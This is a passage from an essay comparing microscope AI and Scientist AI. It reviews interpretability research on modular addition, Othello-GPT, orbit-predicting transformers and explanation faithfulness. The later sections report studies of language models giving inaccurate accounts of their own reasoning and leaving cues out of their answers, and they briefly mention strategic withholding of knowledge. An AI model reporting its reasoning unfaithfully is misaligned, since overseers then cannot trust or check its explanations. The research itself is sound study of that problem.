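To find the algorithm, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies stood out in the network's representation of the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Weighted sums of cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

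They then tested this reading by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. Removing everything else reduced the error by 70%, though it was already tiny. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas raised the error by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged, which is strong evidence that the formulas describe what those neurons compute.

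Researchers have found similar structure in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of the numbers a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

### A different algorithm for the same task

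Two networks can both arrange numbers in circles and still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much each part of the input influences the others. In the other, they kept attention constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

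A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by determining which slice of the "pizza" the midpoint falls in. This gives each answer the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. At frequency 14 in the modulo-113 example, the Clock score of the right answer to 100 + 30 is 1, while the Pizza score would be about 0.52. For 65 + 65, which has the same answer, both scores would be 1. The Pizza method fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all lie at the centre, even though these pairs have different sums. Using several circles with different frequencies can make up for this weakness.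 The constant-attention network got only 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, but 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart by the scores they produce. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. So a researcher who found the circles and assumed the network used the Clock algorithm would have been mostly right about its outputs despite being wrong about its method.

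McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since described both algorithms as versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. This theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but the frequencies can do something similar. At frequency 14, the numbers 9, 17 and 25 are close neighbours, so they get similar scores. At other frequencies 17 has different neighbours, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

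A few months later, a largely overlapping team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a true Clock network, the combined points should lie on the edge of the circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The paper concludes that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This conclusion is based on hundreds of circuits, which makes it stronger than one based on a few examples, but the question may not be settled. All these researchers agree that the networks place numbers on circles, but they disagree about what the networks do next, even though the networks have only one layer of attention and the researchers already understood the task.

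### From the network to its subject

Nanda and colleagues learned how a network adds numbers modulo 113, but they learned no new fact about addition. Mathematicians have long known that these numbers behave like rotations of a circle, and this knowledge helped the researchers recognise the sines and cosines in the network's weights. Someone who had never heard of modular arithmetic could have found the same sines and cosines, but would still have had to work out that they describe addition on a 113-hour clock.

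The reader also has to separate facts about the subject from features of the particular network. Every network that adds modulo 113 has to account for the numbers starting again at 0 after 112. But addition does not require the particular frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In the account by McCracken and colleagues, a modest number of randomly chosen frequencies would be enough. Breiman had met the same problem in his small networks.

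Intervening on a network shows which features cause its answers, but not whether those features belong to the things it classifies. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If a researcher removed the "fingers" feature from such a network, it might stop recognising the fish. This would show that fingers influence the network's answer. It would also reveal that people like to be photographed with their catch, but a reader would be wrong to take the link between fingers and fish as a fact about fish.

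Byrnes hoped that Olah's team would extract not only features but also the relations between them, including which things cause others and how parts combine into wholes. Without these, people can't work out what would happen if something were different, or make plans. He imagined an interface that searches through causal pathways for ways to bring about a desired result. The addition network shows why a list of features is not enough. Its sines and cosines of a and b would be just as useful for subtracting the two numbers as for adding them, so one has to find the rule that combines these features to learn that the network adds.

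In an empirical subject, researchers also have to check whether the relations they find in a network are causal. The meteorologist might find that her network combines falling pressure and a change of wind to predict rain. These could cause the rain or only tend to come before it, and the network may predict equally well in either case, as long as the weather keeps following the same pattern. To find out which is true, she could compare the relation with known physics or look for situations in which the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

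Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of microscope AI a little more modestly than Byrnes does. Researchers would gain insight into the predictors a network has found in a dataset, some of which may be new to science, though a predictor need not be a cause. Sharkey and colleagues think networks have an advantage over older methods of analysis because of the kinds of data they can handle. Statistical methods and readable models reflect what their users already expect, usually assume simple linear relationships, and cannot handle huge datasets that mix text, images and measurements.

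They think current methods already allow some versions of microscope AI, and cite examples from chess to immune cells. But few scientists can use it so far, because it takes expertise in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to notice when a pattern in the network is new and important. In many fields, hardly anyone has all three.

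## When a network that predicts well contains a theory

Microscope AI relies on the assumption that a network which predicts a subject accurately has learned something about how the subject works. If it hasn't, people who inspect it would learn little, even with perfect tools. Researchers have tested this assumption on board games and planetary orbits, where they already know the right theory and can check whether a network has found it.

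### Local rules, state models and laws

A network may predict well because it contains many local rules, each working in a narrow range of cases. It may also contain a state model, which tracks the current situation, or a general law, which determines how any situation leads to the next. One network can contain all three.

In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the arrangement of discs on the board, and the law is the pair of rules that determine which moves are legal and how each move changes the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines games of this kind by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves for each board, and an update rule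 that gives the next board after each move.

| | In Othello | For a planet | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule | If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent | In this part of this kind of orbit, bend the path slightly to the left (an illustration) | Accuracy on new cases |
| State model | The owner of every square | Masses, relative positions and velocities | Response to intervention |
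| Law | The rules for legal moves and captures | Newton's law of gravitation | Transfer to a new question |

Testing a network on new cases shows whether it has only memorised its training data, and unusual cases are likely to expose rules that are too narrow. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), for example, tests whether networks can reconstruct a chess position from a list of random legal moves, which look very different from human play. To test whether a network models the state of something, such as a chess board, researchers edit its internal representation of that state and check whether its predictions change to match. Learning a law should also help a network answer kinds of questions it was never trained on. Newton's law gives the force on a planet as well as its path, so a network that used it to predict paths should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces.

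### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

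They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this board by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that cannot. The network could not have learned these impossible positions from its training games, although it may have learned rules for smaller patterns within them.

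The linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for these labels were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. The researchers could now change the owner of a square in the network's representation by adding a single direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

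From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler checks may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

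Whether Othello-GPT also contains the law is less clear. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe its neurons with decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect particular patterns that make a move legal. Earlier work that they describe found the table's local rule about A4 in a single neuron. The rule is only a good guess, because nothing in the row changes colour if, for instance, D4 is empty and the move at A4 captured discs along a diagonal.

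Singh and colleagues also disabled the neurons that respond to a given pattern. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the probability of the move that pattern makes legal to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. Disabling the same neurons had this effect in only 0.76% of cases when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but most of the time the network could still predict the move without them.

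An Othello rulebook states a single capture rule that covers every square and direction, whereas the network appears to have many separate detectors. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) nevertheless describes Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) offer some support for this view in *From States to Dynamics*. Their linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. However, a large enough collection of local rules could produce the same signals. The evidence that the network models the state of the board is much stronger than the evidence that it has learned a compact law.

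At least one game-playing network relies on more than rules of this kind. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, internally represents the best future moves and depends on these representations in some positions (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

### From orbits to forces

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also made it possible to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

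Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none of them resembled the true law,

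F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. One of the formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), in which distance plays no part.

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about that mass, so predicting the force from the path alone might be an unfair test. Vafa and colleagues accounted for this in the test on our solar system by scaling the forces within each orbit, so the mass cancelled out. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from each orbit it had to complete. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions again implied a nonsensical law.

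As a control, they ran the test on a program that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. Its predictions led to the correct law in all five samples. Yet this program contained no law either, since it predicted each force from the two most similar states in its training data. A program can therefore pass the test with only a usable record of the state, and the network's failure suggests that it lacked even this, at least in a form it could apply to the new task. In another experiment that supports this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets in which the answers were simple functions of the state. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

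### Training choices that favour a law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so. A linear probe on its representations of the bins explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this badly will struggle to compute the distances that gravity depends on. In simpler experiments with waves, fewer bins and more data both helped. According to a formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results, maintaining the same quality with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times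 as much data.

The researchers next trained a network on plain numerical coordinates. At first its small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust, and it then predicted orbits better than the versions with bins. It still did not learn Newton's law until the researchers limited its input to the last two positions instead of 100.

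The reason is that Newton's law determines acceleration. If **r**<sub>i</sub> is the planet's position relative to the sun at step i, M is the sun's mass and the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

**r**<sub>i+1</sub> ≈ 2**r**<sub>i</sub> − **r**<sub>i−1</sub> − GM(Δt)²**r**<sub>i</sub>/|**r**<sub>i</sub>|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one, which comes from the sun's pull, bends the path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute something like the last term. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and follow that.

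The probe results matched this explanation. In the network given two positions, linear probes explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force but only about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and size. In the network given 100 positions, they explained about 90% of the variation in the force and 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and size.

The network that saw more points also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Engineers who chose the most accurate predictor would therefore have got Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. Ellipses are still a real discovery about orbits, but they apply to fewer questions than the force does.

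Liu and colleagues used an easier setting than Vafa and colleagues did. Every sun had the same mass, so their network never had to learn how mass enters the law. Their evidence for the force also comes from probes, which do not show that the network could use the force to answer a new question. They knew that two positions would be enough because they knew Newton's law. In a field without a known law, researchers would have to try several input lengths and would not know in advance which to trust.

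### How far the experiments support the premise

The case for microscope AI rests on three claims:

1. A network cannot predict a complex subject accurately without learning some structure.
2. This structure belongs to the subject, rather than only to the dataset or the network.
3. People can separate the structure from the rest of the network.

There is strong evidence that a network needs structure to predict new cases accurately. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, and Othello-GPT still predicted well when a quarter of them were left out of its training data. But that structure may be a large collection of local rules rather than anything a scientist would call a theory.

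The results are more mixed on whether the structure found in a network belongs to the subject. Othello-GPT's board clearly does, and it is not a quirk of one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. But training rewards a network only for the parts of the state that affect its predictions. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced boards with the right set of legal moves. Some of what a transformer had learned by predicting moves did carry over to new questions about the board, even if it was not a complete model of the board. The transformer did better on these questions than one that started from random weights. For example, it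 was 95.6% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4%.

Separating the structure worked for the Othello board, where researchers could label every square in advance. Even then, Li and colleagues missed the simpler representation because they looked for black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Liu and colleagues point out that probing for force likewise requires someone to think of force first. Nobody in these experiments extracted a law they did not already know. Vafa and colleagues cite one study that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network, but the network's designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

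### Consequences for the two proposals

People who use microscope AI can find only what training has put into the network. With better tools, people studying the orbit network built by Vafa and colleagues might have learned how it continues an orbit so accurately, but they would probably not have found a law of gravity. Hubinger's first step, training a predictive network on the data, therefore needs care. Users may have to train several networks under different restrictions, compare what they find in each, and sometimes study a less accurate predictor because it has learned a more general rule.

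With Scientist AI, we would ask for the law directly, and the system's preference for short theories favours Newton's formula over thousands of local rules. But a system can state a law without using it in its predictions. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems, along with a few of the forces, and asked them to predict the remaining forces without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text and they could presumably have recited it. The experiment was small, and newer models may do better, but a Scientist AI could have the same problem if its Explainer proposed Newton's law while its Predictor relied on fitting ellipses.

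## Whether stated hypotheses match the computation behind the predictions

If a Scientist AI stated Newton's law but predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, the accuracy of its forecasts would be no evidence for the law. People have many other reasons to believe Newton's law, but for a new hypothesis about a disease, the system's accurate predictions might be the main reason to take it seriously, and they are evidence for it only if they depend on it. The Predictor would also give the hypothesis a probability, but people can't check its record on unobserved causes as easily as they can check its forecasts.

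### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, engineers could train a separate text generator on human-written explanations. It would learn to write convincing ones, but nothing in its training would tie them to the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

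Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simple case of a model's explanation not matching its computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It used parallel routes, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That is a good explanation of how to add, which the model had presumably learned from people's writing, but it is a false account of what the model did.

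Other language models seem to use a method even further from the one taught in school. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward. They add two numbers by combining their positions much as the Clock algorithm combines angles, and interventions on the models supported this account. A person who learned to carry the one from such a model would learn something true about arithmetic, but not how the model itself adds.

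You can't detect this kind of mismatch by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this tool, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reasoned.

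Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting Rudin's case for readable models without testing whether the models are in fact "inherently interpretable". They doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be perfectly faithful, since it has to leave something out. They prefer to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and inputs. Scientist AI's explanations might likewise be faithful enough on some questions and not on others.

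### The argument for Scientist AI

A claim that a stated hypothesis matches the computation could mean any of three things:

- The hypothesis influences the answer.
- Its words mean to the model what they mean to us.
- It leaves out nothing important.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give an argument that bears on all three. It has five premises:

1. The system expresses its latent variables as statements in natural language, and the Explainer has to state which ones it relies on.
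2. The Predictor scores each statement, and these scores feed into the final answer.
3. Errors in the answer lead to corrections in the scores during training, so the statements have to contribute to accuracy.
4. A rationale that sounds right but does not support its conclusion violates the rules of probability, which raises the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce).
5. The statements keep their ordinary meaning, because the same words have to fit many kinds of evidence.

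Bengio and colleagues conclude that people could audit any of a Scientist AI's knowledge that can be put into words. Nobody has trained a Scientist AI yet, so the evidence on their premises comes from other kinds of systems.

### Whether a statement influences the answer

Suppose a patient has an infection, and the Explainer proposes the statement z, "The infection is bacterial." Its rival is that the infection is viral. For any question y about this patient, the explained route combines the two possibilities as follows, where x is everything the system has been told:

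Q(y|x) = Q(z|x) × Q(y|x, z) + Q(not z|x) × Q(y|x, not z).

Suppose a patient's infection has a 0.6 probability of being bacterial and a 0.4 probability of being viral (all numbers here are invented). The Predictor gives the patient a 0.91 probability of being well again within a month if the infection is bacterial and 0.90 if it is viral, so the overall probability is 0.906. It gives an antibiotic a 0.95 probability of bringing the fever down within two days if the infection is bacterial and 0.20 if it is viral, so the overall probability is 0.65.

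A blood test now raises the probability of a bacterial infection to 0.9. The answer about recovery barely changes, from 0.906 to 0.909, while the answer about the fever rises from 0.65 to 0.875. The statement about the infection therefore explains the answer about the fever but not the one about recovery, though it would seem a sensible reason for both.

In training, too, outcomes that depend on a statement z teach the Predictor to judge it well, while other outcomes teach it almost nothing about z. A common training loss is −log Q(y|x), which is small when the system gave a high probability to what actually happened. With this loss, each observed outcome pushes the probability of z in proportion to a ratio, which is the difference between the outcome's probability if z is true and if z is false, divided by its overall probability. If the fever falls, the ratio is 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15.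 If the patient recovers within a month, it is 0.01/0.906, or about 0.01.

Requiring the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true doesn't guarantee that the claim's truth will affect the prediction. A Predictor might forecast what a company spokesman will write just from the company's interests, whether or not his statements are true. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. That should help, because a statement that has no effect on the answer doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

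Training penalises incoherent rationales, because the only function with zero loss is the posterior, which satisfies the rules of probability. If the explained route gave the fever question 0.65 while the direct route gave it 0.30, at least one of these numbers would be wrong. (The 2026 paper accepts that a real Predictor will never be exactly consistent.) But an irrelevant statement breaks none of these rules. The probabilities 0.91 and 0.90 are coherent, and so would be a list of ten true facts about the patient that leave the answer unchanged. A doctor could easily mistake such a list for a justification. To prevent this, the system would also have to show how the answer changes when each statement is false.

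The explained route has a clear advantage over an ordinary written explanation because it calculates the answer from the scores of the statements, which makes the explanation faithful by construction at that level. But the scores still come from an opaque network that sees the whole context x as well as the statements z, so the network can take most of its answer from x and largely ignore z.

The direct route never writes any statements down. If it also returned 0.65, the two routes would agree on the number, but we wouldn't know whether they had reached it in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that models which make the same predictions use the same reasoning. The modular addition networks that Zhong and colleagues studied are a reason to doubt that assumption.

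In existing language models, a written explanation can have little influence on the answer. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, looks like the reasoning behind that answer. Researchers have tested whether it is by cutting chains of thought short, rephrasing them or inserting mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. This result is a little ambiguous because a model might notice an inserted mistake and silently correct it. The same paper cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than how the model works inside. The tests are still worth running on a Scientist AI, where researchers could flip the truth value of a statement and compare the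 answers.

### Whether the words keep their meaning

A statement can pass this test of influence even if the model uses it to represent something other than its ordinary meaning. Suppose we replaced "The infection is bacterial" with the label Z17 everywhere in the system. The answer would still be 0.95 if Z17 were true and 0.20 if it were false. The test depends on how the statement affects the calculation, and a meaningless label can affect it in the same way.

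For example, the Predictor might have learned to treat "The infection is bacterial" as if it meant "A doctor would call this infection bacterial." For most patients, the two statements are either both true or both false. To test which meaning the Predictor uses, researchers could describe a patient whose doctor has diagnosed a bacterial infection but whose laboratory results prove that the cause is a virus. If the Predictor still gave "The infection is bacterial" a high probability, its answer would be based on the doctor's opinion rather than the infection.

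In section 3.6.4 of the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues present separating facts from claims as a response to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. The separation gives the system one sentence for the infection and another for the doctor's opinion of it, but it does not ensure that the network will interpret the first sentence as we do. The section also does not address whether a stated cause describes how the network reached its answer.

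The 2026 paper also argues that a hidden second meaning would make the model's description of the world longer, so it would be justified only if it explained more of the data. Where the evidence fits two readings, the Predictor should express uncertainty instead of settling on the wrong one. This argument is reasonable against arbitrary or bizarre meanings, but weaker against "A doctor would call this infection bacterial", which is also short and would explain many medical records. As with popular myths, the data would have to include enough cases in which the doctors were wrong to distinguish this meaning from the literal one.

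After the November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest. He named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift. He said he had arguments that this shouldn't happen but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the meanings match those of a normal language model. That test would catch large shifts, but a normal language model learns from what people write, so it might make the same mistake of confusing an infection with what doctors say about it.

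### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Existing systems called concept bottleneck models make predictions through variables with human names. In a model that identifies birds, for example, one part scores a photo for concepts such as "red breast" and "curved beak", which people have labelled in the training photos. A second part predicts the species from these scores alone. Unlike Scientist AI's Predictor, this second part cannot use the original input, so the named concepts must influence its answer.

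Concept scores may also carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. In a hypothetical example, one red-breasted species lives in woodland and another lives by the water. If engineers train the part of the model that scores concepts together with the part that uses those scores to name the species, the first part might learn to score "red breast" at 0.91 when the background is woodland and 0.97 when it is water. Both scores correctly indicate a red breast, but the second part can now treat anything above 0.94 as the waterside species. A user would read that the model recognised the bird by its breast, when it had used the background to tell the two species apart.

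Several design changes can reduce leakage. Engineers can train the first part only on the concept labels, so that training doesn't reward it for encoding the background in its scores, although the second part may still pick up accidental patterns in those scores. They can also round every score to yes or no, which removes the information in the decimals. Even then, ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and the model could use an unusual one as a code for something else. Another option is to add a separate channel for information that the concepts don't cover. The model is then less likely to encode that information in the concept scores, and engineers can measure how much the answer depends on the separate channel, but that part of the explanation remains unreadable.

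Scientist AI's explained route already includes something like the rounding step, because the system draws a definite truth value for each statement before it predicts the answer. Information could still leak through the choice of statements. If the Explainer wrote "The infection is bacterial" for one group of patients and "Bacteria caused the infection" for another, the Predictor might learn to treat the wording as a signal. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with rephrased questions, which could reveal this if researchers also rephrased the Explainer's statements. A larger concern is that the Predictor has access to the full context, so information can affect the answer without passing through the statements. Every statement could then mean exactly what it says and still account for only part of the answer.

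### Whether the statements leave anything out

One way to measure omissions is to plant a cue and see whether the model mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and looked at cases in which the cue influenced the model's choice. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems at length before answering), described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases. A DeepSeek model without this training did so in 7%.

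Later measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from about 40% to 90%. The models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their thinking text but in only about 28.6% in their answers to users, so they often put the information into words but left it out of their answers. A Scientist AI could avoid this particular omission if it showed users the same statements that it used in the calculation, rather than a summary written afterwards.

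How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that usually acknowledges one type of hint may therefore be unreliable on another, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how complete its explanations are in general.

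Omissions also occur when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both to whether film A came out before film B and to whether B came out before A, with a different argument each time. Something other than those arguments probably determined its answers. Reasoning models did better on these tests but still weren't entirely faithful.

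These results come from models trained to imitate people and, in many cases, to please them. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, makes the model's explanations less faithful. Scientist AI would avoid that kind of training, so it could have a lower rate of omissions. Researchers could test Scientist AI in the same way by adding to the context a fact that changes the Predictor's answer, then checking whether the Explainer proposes a statement about that fact. In the earlier drug example, they could give three reports identical patient numbers and see whether the Explainer proposes "The reports share a source".

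Such tests can only detect omissions that researchers have thought of. They could also miss beliefs that the network cannot put into sentences, a possibility that leads Bengio and colleagues to say in the 2026 paper that they have only partly solved the ELK problem. (A system might also withhold knowledge strategically, which raises separate questions about deception.)

In his 2025 talk, Bengio described the remaining guarantee as one-sided. People can read a probability near 1 as "true", one near 0 as "false", and anything else as "unknown". With enough data and computation, he argued, they could trust a "true" or "false", but the system might answer "unknown" even when the network contained the answer. He considers this sufficient for safety, because people can refuse to take an action unless the system gives a high probability that it is harmless. It is less satisfactory for a scientist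 who asks whether a protein causes a disease, because she learns nothing from "unknown", even though the network may contain the answer.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a new interpretability tool, the Jacobian lens, to study a question related to how much of a model's knowledge could reach its statements. They studied Claude. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how a model's activations affect its eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026)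 place the J-space in a band of the network's middle layers.

The J-space seems to matter for deliberate reasoning. Anthropic reports that once the concept "France" is active there, Claude can use the concept to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. This is encouraging for Scientist AI because it suggests that the intermediate steps of some kinds of reasoning pass through representations that the model can put into words.

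But Anthropic also reports that the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. Much of the skill in scientific prediction may be similarly automatic, like a radiologist's ability to recognise a tumour at a glance. The experiments do not show how much of this skill a model could ever put into words. They also tested a language model that learned largely from human text, and a Predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data might organise its knowledge differently.

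A model may fail to mention a concept even when it can put it into words. Claude 3.5 Haiku surely had the vocabulary to say that it had worked out the last digit separately, yet its explanation described carrying the one. With a tool like the Jacobian lens, researchers could compare the concepts active inside a Scientist AI with the statements its Explainer proposes. If "shared source" were active in the network but the doctor's explanation didn't mention it, they would have found an omission they couldn't detect from the answer and explanation alone.

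## How much each proposal depends on progress in interpretability

A Scientist AI would produce statements with or without interpretability tools, but people would need the tools to check those statements against the concepts active inside its network. With microscope AI, people would have no knowledge to read until they had used the tools to extract it from the network.

Suppose both systems have learned from the same medical records that a certain protein contributes to a disease. Without interpretability tools, the team with the microscope AI has only a file of weights, while the team with the Scientist AI has a sentence naming the protein and a probability of 0.8. The second team could test in a laboratory whether the protein contributes to the disease, but the experiment would not show whether the 0.8 came from the evidence in the AI's explanation or from something else in the network.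 This matters little if the experiment takes a week, but more if the statement concerns a treatment's effects after thirty years or the harm a proposed action might do, because people would have to decide before they could find out whether the statement was true.

### If the tools stopped improving

The table shows what would happen to each part of the two designs if interpretability made no progress after 2026, assuming that engineers can build Scientist AI.

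| Part of the design | Use of interpretability | With present tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI: training the network | None | No change |
| Microscope AI: checking the network for optimization | Verification | Researchers might find some optimization but could not rule it out |
| Microscope AI: reading what the network has learned | Product | Specialists could find individual patterns |
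| Scientist AI: rewriting the data | None | No change |
| Scientist AI: the Predictor's probabilities | Verification | People would get the numbers, but could score only those about events they later observe |
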